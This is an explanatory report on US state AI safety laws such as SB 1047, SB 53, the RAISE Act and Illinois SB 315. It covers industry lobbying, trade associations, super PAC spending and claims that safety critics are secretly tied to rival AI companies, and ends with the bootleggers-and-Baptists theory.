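# How AI companies fight safety legislation, and the claim that their critics work for rivals

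## What are the laws in dispute, and who are the parties?

On 19 August 2025, a process server went to Tyler Johnston's home with subpoenas from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Johnston founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that keeps watch on AI companies, and is its only employee. The papers were third-party subpoenas, which are legal orders that a party to a lawsuit obtains to make an outsider hand over documents or testify. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, interpreted them as suggesting that the group was a front for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

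The visit was part of a longer American dispute over AI safety legislation. Since 2024, state legislators have passed several bills meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. The companies that train those models, known as frontier developers, have fought some of the bills and supported others, and several have asked Congress to override state rules altogether. The companies' opponents are safety groups, nonprofits that campaign for rules against severe harm from AI. Companies and their allies often answer these groups on the merits, but sometimes they instead make a linkage claim, a statement or hint that a competitor or some other undisclosed interest pays the critic or directs its work. At first the competitor was usually Musk or Meta, the owner of Facebook, and later it was more often Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

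### The bills

California's Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, went furthest but never became law. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, which only a few companies could afford. The text that both chambers passed in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to protect such a model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Its strictest rule would have barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state attorney general could have sued, and employees who reported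 violations would have had legal protection.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that he objected because the bill singled out models by their size and cost, not by whether they were used in high-risk settings. He said it would miss smaller, specialized systems and might give the public a "false sense of security". Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report led to SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

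SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require models to pass any test. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular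 standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. So a company can release a model that outsiders consider dangerous and still comply, if it describes its procedures honestly and follows them.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write and enforce rules.

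Illinois followed with SB 315, which borrows most of its definitions and duties from the other two states but also requires independent audits, which California had dropped after the veto. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they are complying with their own frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the result. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 for the bill in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

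| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
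| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |

All of these laws face the threat of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute on its own, so agencies have to win in court or Congress has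 to legislate. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that a single federal framework was still the main demand of the industry's political committees in July 2026.

California and Illinois both let a developer satisfy parts of the state law by following equivalent federal rules, if any are ever adopted. Illinois also requires that the federal rules include independent audits.

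### The parties

The main frontier developers in these disputes are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's company xAI, and they don't always take the same side. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling senators in 2023 that there "needs to be incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors", and reports that the company later hired lobbyists to oppose AI bills in Sacramento. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain, and later endorsed SB 53. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have covered xAI. By 2026 positions had shifted again, and Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315.

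Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are major funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to super PACs and that employees who donate do so in a personal capacity.

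Trade associations lobby for many companies at once. Chamber of Progress opposed both SB 1047 and SB 315, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the RAISE Act. An association can fight a bill while a member says little about it in public, so a company's own statements don't fully show what lobbying it funds.

The safety groups are small by comparison. Encode, which worked on both California bills, had three staff in 2025. It campaigned for SB 1047 alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, and the three issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), on the day of the veto. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, is older and better known. Some critics of OpenAI are not safety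 groups. The San Francisco Foundation, a local charity funder, got involved because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and the foundation wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to stay in public service.

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from donors linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founding engineer of Skype, is another prominent donor.

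The White House adviser most closely associated with preemption is David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump picked to lead AI and cryptocurrency policy at the start of his second term. Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, joined as a senior AI policy adviser.

### The rivalries behind the accusations

The AI companies have several quarrels with one another, which makes it harder to dismiss claims that their critics are linked to rivals. The oldest is a personal one between Musk and OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left in 2018. He launched xAI in July 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year, arguing that it had abandoned its original mission. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply that Musk "started a competitor, and then sued us". OpenAI also published emails in which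 Musk had urged the company to raise billions.

Musk's lawsuit came to focus on OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation, which it completed in October 2025. Meta, which trains competing models, had written to California's attorney general in December 2024 asking him to stop the change. Several nonprofits were making similar requests, and Encode filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. With two wealthy competitors and several small critics all opposing the plan, it was not unreasonable for OpenAI to wonder whether they had talked to each other.

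Anthropic's position is different because it openly supports some of the regulation. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021, and it competes with OpenAI for the same customers. Tallinn led its first large funding round and Moskovitz took part, so two of the main donors to AI safety work have also invested in a frontier developer. Anthropic also spends directly on politics. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists a $40 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. These ties are real and mostly public, so the claims about Anthropic have a firmer basis than the claims about Musk. But they don't show that Anthropic pays or instructs any particular group that campaigns for a bill.

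### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that critics are paid by a rival is the most concrete form of linkage claim, and in principle the easiest to check. Checking it requires a record of who gave, how much, when, and what share of the group's budget the payment made up. US nonprofits file annual tax returns that anyone can read, but the public copy of a charity's return normally shows total income without the donors' names. The total alone can rule out some stories. Johnston pointed out to Field that The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 in the previous year, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty about it". Grantmaking foundations must list their recipients, so searching the foundations' returns often works better for identifying donors, unless the money passed through an intermediary that hides its source.

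A looser version of the payment claim concerns the donors' investments. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. This is a fair question about conflicts of interest. But a donor who owns shares in Anthropic is separate from the company, and the shares alone don't show that the donor gave money to help the investment or that Anthropic had any say in the grant.

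The claim that critics coordinate with a rival can be true even if no money changed hands. The evidence would be messages, shared drafts, or meetings at which the two sides agreed who would do what. Taking the same position is weak evidence, since people can do so for unrelated reasons. The San Francisco Foundation and Musk both objected to OpenAI's restructuring, for example, but the foundation had told OpenAI months before its subpoena that it had no relationship with him. Coordination is also hard to disprove, because a group can publish its list of donors but can't show that a conversation never happened. On its website, OpenAI makes this kind of claim about two of its competitors, citing evidence that Musk "coordinated with Mark Zuckerberg", Meta's chief executive, against the company.

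The claim that a critic's proposal would benefit a rival is about the effects of a law, so bank records and private messages have little bearing on it. It resembles the older charge of regulatory capture, the shaping of public rules to serve a regulated company or industry instead of the public. Supporting it requires showing that a rule would burden one competitor more than another. That is hard to show for SB 53, because its heaviest duties apply equally to all large frontier developers and its $500 million revenue threshold spares most startups. The statute also notes that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which suggests a modest extra burden for all of them. The law could still give some advantage to a company whose existing practice matches it most closely, and a stricter bill might give a larger one. But the size of the advantage doesn't show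 who proposed the rule or why. An advocate with no donors or contacts in the industry could draft a bill that benefits Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

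## What do companies do to weaken or stop an AI safety bill?

Companies that want to stop an AI bill mostly lobby in ordinary ways, and don't usually begin by asking who pays the bill's supporters. They meet lawmakers, send letters, work through trade associations, ask for amendments, argue that Congress should act instead of the states, and fund election campaigns. Much of this is routine in American politics, and some of it has improved bills, since legislators have good reason to ask people who build models how something like a shutdown rule would affect a model.

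*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews about US AI policy, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staffers, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers showed each of them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

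| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct contact |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and partnerships that shape what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only favourable ones |
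| Status | 7 | Deference to the expertise or prestige of industry figures |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events and close ties with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours |

These numbers reflect which channels a group of informed people thought were important, not how much each channel changed any bill. The sample wasn't random, the list may have prompted some of the answers, and the researchers approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before the main fight over SB 1047 and more than a year before the industry set up its AI super PACs, which probably explains why so few people mentioned donations.

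Most interviewees didn't think regulatory capture had already happened in US AI policy. They mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of those said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is some evidence against the common suspicion that safety bills are mainly a way for large companies to keep out small ones, though three interviews are too few to settle it.

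### Lobbying and letters

A company that opposes a bill can say so publicly, but it can also ask lawmakers for a private meeting, which they seldom refuse. One expert told Wei and colleagues that declining to meet a lobbyist comes across as a snub. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that OpenAI at first took no public position on SB 1047, and its position stayed out of sight for months. In August 2024 a spokeswoman came out against the bill, and it emerged that OpenAI had told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter that the federal government should regulate. Google had formally registered its position as "oppose unless amended", and Meta had registered "concerns".

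Federal law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying Washington, and the totals have risen quickly. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The large technology companies still outspend the firms that work only on AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million. A year later, Meta spent $5.9 million in the quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

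In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google and Microsoft spent more in the same period, about $6.5 million and $5 million, but this was roughly the same as in earlier years. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

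These figures cover all of a company's federal lobbying, so they don't show how much it spent against safety bills. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 included export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic also outspent OpenAI while supporting some of the bills that other companies opposed. The figures exclude state lobbying, such as spending in Sacramento on SB 53 or in Albany on the RAISE Act.

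News coverage isn't a very good guide to how much AI companies lobby. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted the industry's methods into 27 types and looked for them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. They found lobbying in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Part of the difference must come from how they chose the first set. Everyday reporting on AI policy also probably covers announcements and summits much more than meetings with lobbyists.

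Written comments to federal agencies are easier to study because agencies publish them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of a common worry, that companies use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else has the resources to check. They used a language model to extract every source cited in 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal proceedings related to AI, and compared different kinds of commenter. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. They concluded that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone. This fits the interviews, in which only one person mentioned information overload. But citations measure only what companies put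 in writing, and a company that can get a private meeting may not need a well-referenced comment.

### Trade associations

Trade associations can oppose a bill on behalf of members that stay quiet. TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. Microsoft's lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but would prefer a national law.

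Associations also make an industry look united. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the appearance of industry consensus is "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments so often defer to it. The consensus may not be real. Two of the European experts thought larger corporations have more control over what associations decide. TechNet opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic, one of its members, was offering to support the bill if legislators amended it.

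The Computer & Communications Industry Association, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance also opposed New York's RAISE Act. Tech:NYC's members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Meta belongs to the AI Alliance as well. Google and Meta therefore had more than one association arguing against the bill on their behalf. This doesn't prove that either company asked for the opposition, since associations rarely publish how they reach a position. A legislator can ask each member whether it agrees. Anthropic publicly criticized the bill itself, through its policy chief, Jack Clark.

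### What SB 1047 said and what opponents said about it

The argument over SB 1047 was partly about whether its opponents were describing the bill correctly. Lovely, who supported the bill and accused some of its critics of lying, compared several of their claims with the bill's text. He was right about most of them, but a few were better supported than he acknowledged.

The most alarming claim was that founders could go to jail for innocent paperwork mistakes. It referred to a provision in earlier versions of the bill that required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so it wouldn't have covered an honest error in a safety plan or a failure to foresee how somebody might misuse a model. Wiener denied that the bill would send founders to jail for such mistakes, and legislators removed the perjury provision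 in August 2024.

Andreessen Horowitz presented its opposition as a defence of "little tech", meaning new startups. But no new startup trains a model that costs enough to reach the bill's $100 million threshold. The bill would also have covered a company that modified somebody else's model, but only if it spent more than $10 million on the additional training. If the firm meant that startups would have to comply, it was wrong about nearly all of them.

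Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a better version of the argument. Many startups build on models that larger companies release for anyone to download and alter. If the threat of liability made those companies stop releasing models, startups would lose models they depend on, even though the bill didn't apply to them. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," LeCun wrote. The cost threshold doesn't answer this prediction, because it was about how Meta and other companies would behave, which also meant that Meta had some power to make it come true.

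Opponents connected with Andreessen Horowitz wrote that developers would have to certify that their models "cannot be used to cause harm", which would be impossible. The bill then required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Even so, nobody could be sure what would count as reasonable in a field with few agreed tests. Legislators later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", which courts know from negligence cases.

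The other dispute concerned the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that this "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener replied that the rule was never meant to cover those copies, and he amended the bill to make this clear. The earlier wording was ambiguous, so the objection was fair, but it no longer applied after the amendment.

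Some objections were sound, or at least didn't depend on misreading anything. One was Newsom's complaint that cost and computing power are crude measures of danger. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", which made it hard to say what developers should have to do. Lofgren also thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical risks to human existence. But Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors told Lovely that they were mainly concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction, and the bill's definition of critical harm supports this.

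### Asking for amendments

A company can also offer to support a bill, or drop its opposition, if legislators change it. This may be the hardest method for outsiders to judge, because a company will describe its proposals as improvements whether it wants a workable law or an ineffective one.

Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is the best-documented case. The company said it would support the bill if legislators amended it, and its most important request was about when the state could enforce it. The draft allowed the state to act against a developer with inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted developers to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe. It called this a "deterrence model" and argued that it would let safety practices develop along with the technology.

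There is a reasonable case for relying on deterrence when nobody yet knows which precautions work, but deterrence punishes companies only after the harm, and the bill was about catastrophes. Some safety groups had expected Anthropic to welcome the bill and were disappointed. Wiener said he liked most of the company's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic's cautiously favourable letter to Newsom about the amended bill suggests that its requests were not just an attempt to kill the bill, but they did narrow what the state could do.

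OpenAI's position on SB 53 was less clear. In August 2025 it published a letter to Newsom that didn't name the bill but was plainly relevant to it. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. It called this harmonization. That October, Encode accused OpenAI of trying to undermine the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had only sought to harmonize SB 53 with other standards.

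But KQED had reported that OpenAI hired lobbyists to oppose AI bills in Sacramento, and others who followed the bill considered the company an opponent. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, saw the letter as an attempt to remove the bill's substance while leaving the bill in place.

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Kwon may well have been right that OpenAI never asked the legislature to reject SB 53. But the change OpenAI wanted would have let a company replace the state's duties with a commitment made elsewhere. How much this would have weakened the law depends on whether the other commitment included the same duties. A federal testing agreement, for instance, needn't require a company to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers. Legislators accepted part of the idea by including a provision in SB 53 that recognizes equivalent federal rules. OpenAI's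 request can therefore fairly be called both "harmonization" and "lobbying to weaken the bill", since it would probably have had that effect.

### The patchwork argument

The industry argues against almost every state bill by saying that fifty sets of rules would create a patchwork no company could follow. Harmonization is a mild form of this argument. The industry usually concludes that Congress should pass one law that overrides the states' laws. OpenAI, Meta, Google, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association have all supported preemption. Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate removed in July 2025.

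The three state laws already differ on reporting deadlines and audits, and keeping track of all of them adds to a developer's compliance costs. For now, though, the differences are small because the states have copied much from one another, and the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford the lawyers.

A bigger problem with the argument is timing. When trade groups said in 2024 that California should wait for national standards, Republicans were already promising to repeal the executive order those standards would come from, as Lovely pointed out. Wiener said he would prefer one strong federal law but didn't expect Congress to pass it. A federal law with similar duties would move regulation from the states to the federal government. But if a company asks Congress to block state laws first and write national rules later, it is asking for a period with hardly any rules, which might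 be long. Google has endorsed preemption together with a light federal framework, which falls somewhere in between.

The patchwork complaint is one of several stock arguments that Birhane and colleagues counted in their 100 articles. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of them. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, appeals to competitiveness in 12%, and complaints about inconsistent rules in 7%. The 7% figure would probably be higher today, since the Reuters articles that made up three quarters of the sample date from before the moratorium fight.

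These percentages are rough. The two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100, and they settled the rest by discussion. The researchers also describe the arguments as ways to rationalize capture, which assumes that capture is happening. A company that complains about inconsistent rules may be right. Wei and colleagues use the stricter definition, under which capture requires a policy that harms the public interest, and that seems better for judging a bill.

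Companies and sympathetic lawmakers sometimes argue that regulation should wait for more scientific evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares such calls to the "deny and delay" strategy of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. It also points out that the companies that the rules would affect hold much of the missing evidence. The comparison doesn't refute the view that the science is immature, which may be true even if it helps the companies. But the argument for waiting is weaker against a law like SB 53, which makes developers publish some of the information that regulators lack.

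### Super PACs

Election spending can change a legislator's vote on a bill even if none of the money is spent in their district. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the strategy, which comes from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake raised a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulations its donors disliked, and gave generously to friendly candidates in both parties. A legislator who has seen a colleague punished this way may avoid the subject even if nobody threatens them.

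Announcing plans to fund candidates may be enough to influence elected officials. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, applies the Fairshake model to AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found from federal filings that the network had received $125 million from Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. Leading the Future passes most of its money to other committees. Of the roughly $52 million it had paid out by early November 2026, $20 million each went to Think Big, aimed at Democratic voters, and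 American Mission, aimed at Republicans.

The two committees run advertisements that contradict each other. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", the movement behind Trump. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns by the AI-funded networks and found that they often didn't mention it either, at a time when polls showed distrust of AI among voters of both parties. Voters who saw such an advertisement had no way to tell that its sponsor cared about AI law, though candidates and their staff almost certainly knew.

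Public First, the rival network that favours safety rules, also has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans, and some of its advertisements don't mention AI either. So using these methods isn't by itself evidence that a group's cause is good or bad.

Leading the Future differs in how its committees report their payments. A super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission whom it pays and for what. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) summarizes a complaint that the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed in May 2026. The complaint alleges that Think Big and American Mission each sent nearly all its money to a single company, set up soon after the committee itself, and that these companies exist to conceal who really received the money. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint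 Says* (2026) adds that the companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. More than 90% of each committee's spending went to them, over $10 million in the first months of 2026.

By late October the sum had passed $30 million, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Leading the Future didn't answer The Intercept's request for comment. The complaint is still an allegation. The filings name the network's main donors, but the arrangement hides which firms made the advertisements, how much they charged, and whether any of them also worked for the candidates.

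The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, discloses less, because this kind of nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, draws on a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz. Lorenz reported that Build American AI had paid for social media posts through outside vendors, and that influencers with left-leaning audiences published the posts without revealing who was behind them. Build American AI has also sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* compares it to one that a cryptocurrency group used to score politicians on their support for that industry.

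In August and September 2025, Meta announced two super PACs of its own for state elections, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and promised tens of millions of dollars to each. State elections are a logical target for a company worried about state bills, and money goes further in a race for a state legislature than in one for Congress. Meta was open about its role, but a voter who sees only the name "American Technology Excellence Project" on an advertisement wouldn't guess that Meta is paying for it.

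Estimates of total spending depend on whose money is counted. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms, but this includes Anthropic's money for the other side. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent much less on the general election and still reported $34 million in cash across its network in October. Legislators can expect it to spend that money if they take up another bill.

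Claims about critics' ties to other organizations often accompany these tactics and cost almost nothing to make. When Transformer, an AI policy publication, asked Build American AI to comment on its reporting, the group's director, Nathan Leamer, replied with a list of Transformer's funders and its staff's former employers, including Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

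## Where does the tactic of tying critics to a rival come from?

The suspicion that somebody profits from a safety campaign is much older than AI. Economists have had a theory about it since the 1980s. Politicians and technology companies have often accused their critics of having a hidden backer, and some of those accusations were correct.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The theory comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which the economist Bruce Yandle published while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He wrote that he used to think regulators imposed wasteful rules because they didn't understand economics. In 1976 he took a job reviewing proposed federal regulations and found that many regulators understood economics quite well. He also found that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules.

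Yandle concluded that regulators were trying to limit blame for mistakes, enforcement work and trouble with legislators. Companies and unions wanted protection from competition and new technology. A simple, uniform rule could satisfy all of them, and it was easiest to pass when the public was already worried about something.

His example was laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they got more customers when bars were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for the laws.

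This can work even if the two groups never meet, no money passes between them, and the Baptists don't know that anyone is profiting. The Baptists may also be right about alcohol, since a bootlegger's profits have no bearing on how much harm it does. So the theory can help identify who would benefit from an AI bill, but it isn't evidence that those beneficiaries paid the bill's supporters or coordinated with them.

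In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory". By then, economists and lawyers had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement. This flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any law benefits somebody. Opposition to laws can be analysed the same way, and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, applies the theory to deregulation. An investor who opposes an AI bill in the name of innovation may sincerely believe in innovation and also own shares in companies that would lose money under the bill.

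### Andreessen's version

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen applied the theory of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from startups and open-source software.

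He didn't say which executives he meant, but OpenAI was an obvious candidate. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman had proposed to a Senate committee that the government license companies developing large language models. Lapowsky writes in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Altman has since retreated from that position. So OpenAI was one of the first companies suspected of using AI safety for commercial advantage, and it would later raise similar suspicions about its own critics.

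Andreessen also broadened the theory. Yandle's bootlegger profits from what the law does to competitors. Andreessen added people paid by universities, think tanks or activist groups to criticize AI, and wrote that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". By this definition, nearly every professional campaigner is a bootlegger, including those who campaign against regulation. A researcher's salary isn't the kind of gain Yandle was writing about unless the law itself would bring the researcher money, though it can be a reason to check the research more carefully.

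The essay's evidence was also thin. One of the links Andreessen gave as evidence of paid attacks on AI led to a Stanford report. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar, objected in notes on the essay that the report came from people who already worked at Stanford and described many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

Andreessen's main historical example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that reformers wanted to break up the largest banks, but the banks took control of the reform and are now much larger. The banks did grow, but that doesn't show they got the law they wanted. They lobbied against large parts of it, and some of their growth came from buying failing competitors in 2008, two years before the law passed. To establish his claim, Andreessen would have needed to show which provisions the banks wanted and how those provisions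 helped them.

Still, he was more careful than many who have since borrowed the argument. He accepted that Baptists can be genuine, and wrote that they serve as cover for bootleggers "even when the Baptists are right". He also said that it wasn't enough to identify the people involved and question their motives, and argued that AI has no goals of its own and that predictions of catastrophe aren't testable. Those arguments, if sound, apply equally to volunteers and to people paid by a foundation. But he then questioned the believers' motives, suggesting that some were boasting, some were motivated by pay and some had joined something like a cult.

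### Accusing a hidden funder

In 1995 the White House Counsel's Office prepared a file for journalists who were asking about rumours concerning President Bill Clinton. The file's title, "The Communication Stream of Conspiracy Commerce", referred to the way the right wing conveyed its "fringe stories" to the mainstream press (Mother Jones, 2014). Most of the file was press clippings and material from the Democratic National Committee's researchers. The White House contributed a cover memo of two and a half pages, the press secretary said (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry*, 1997).

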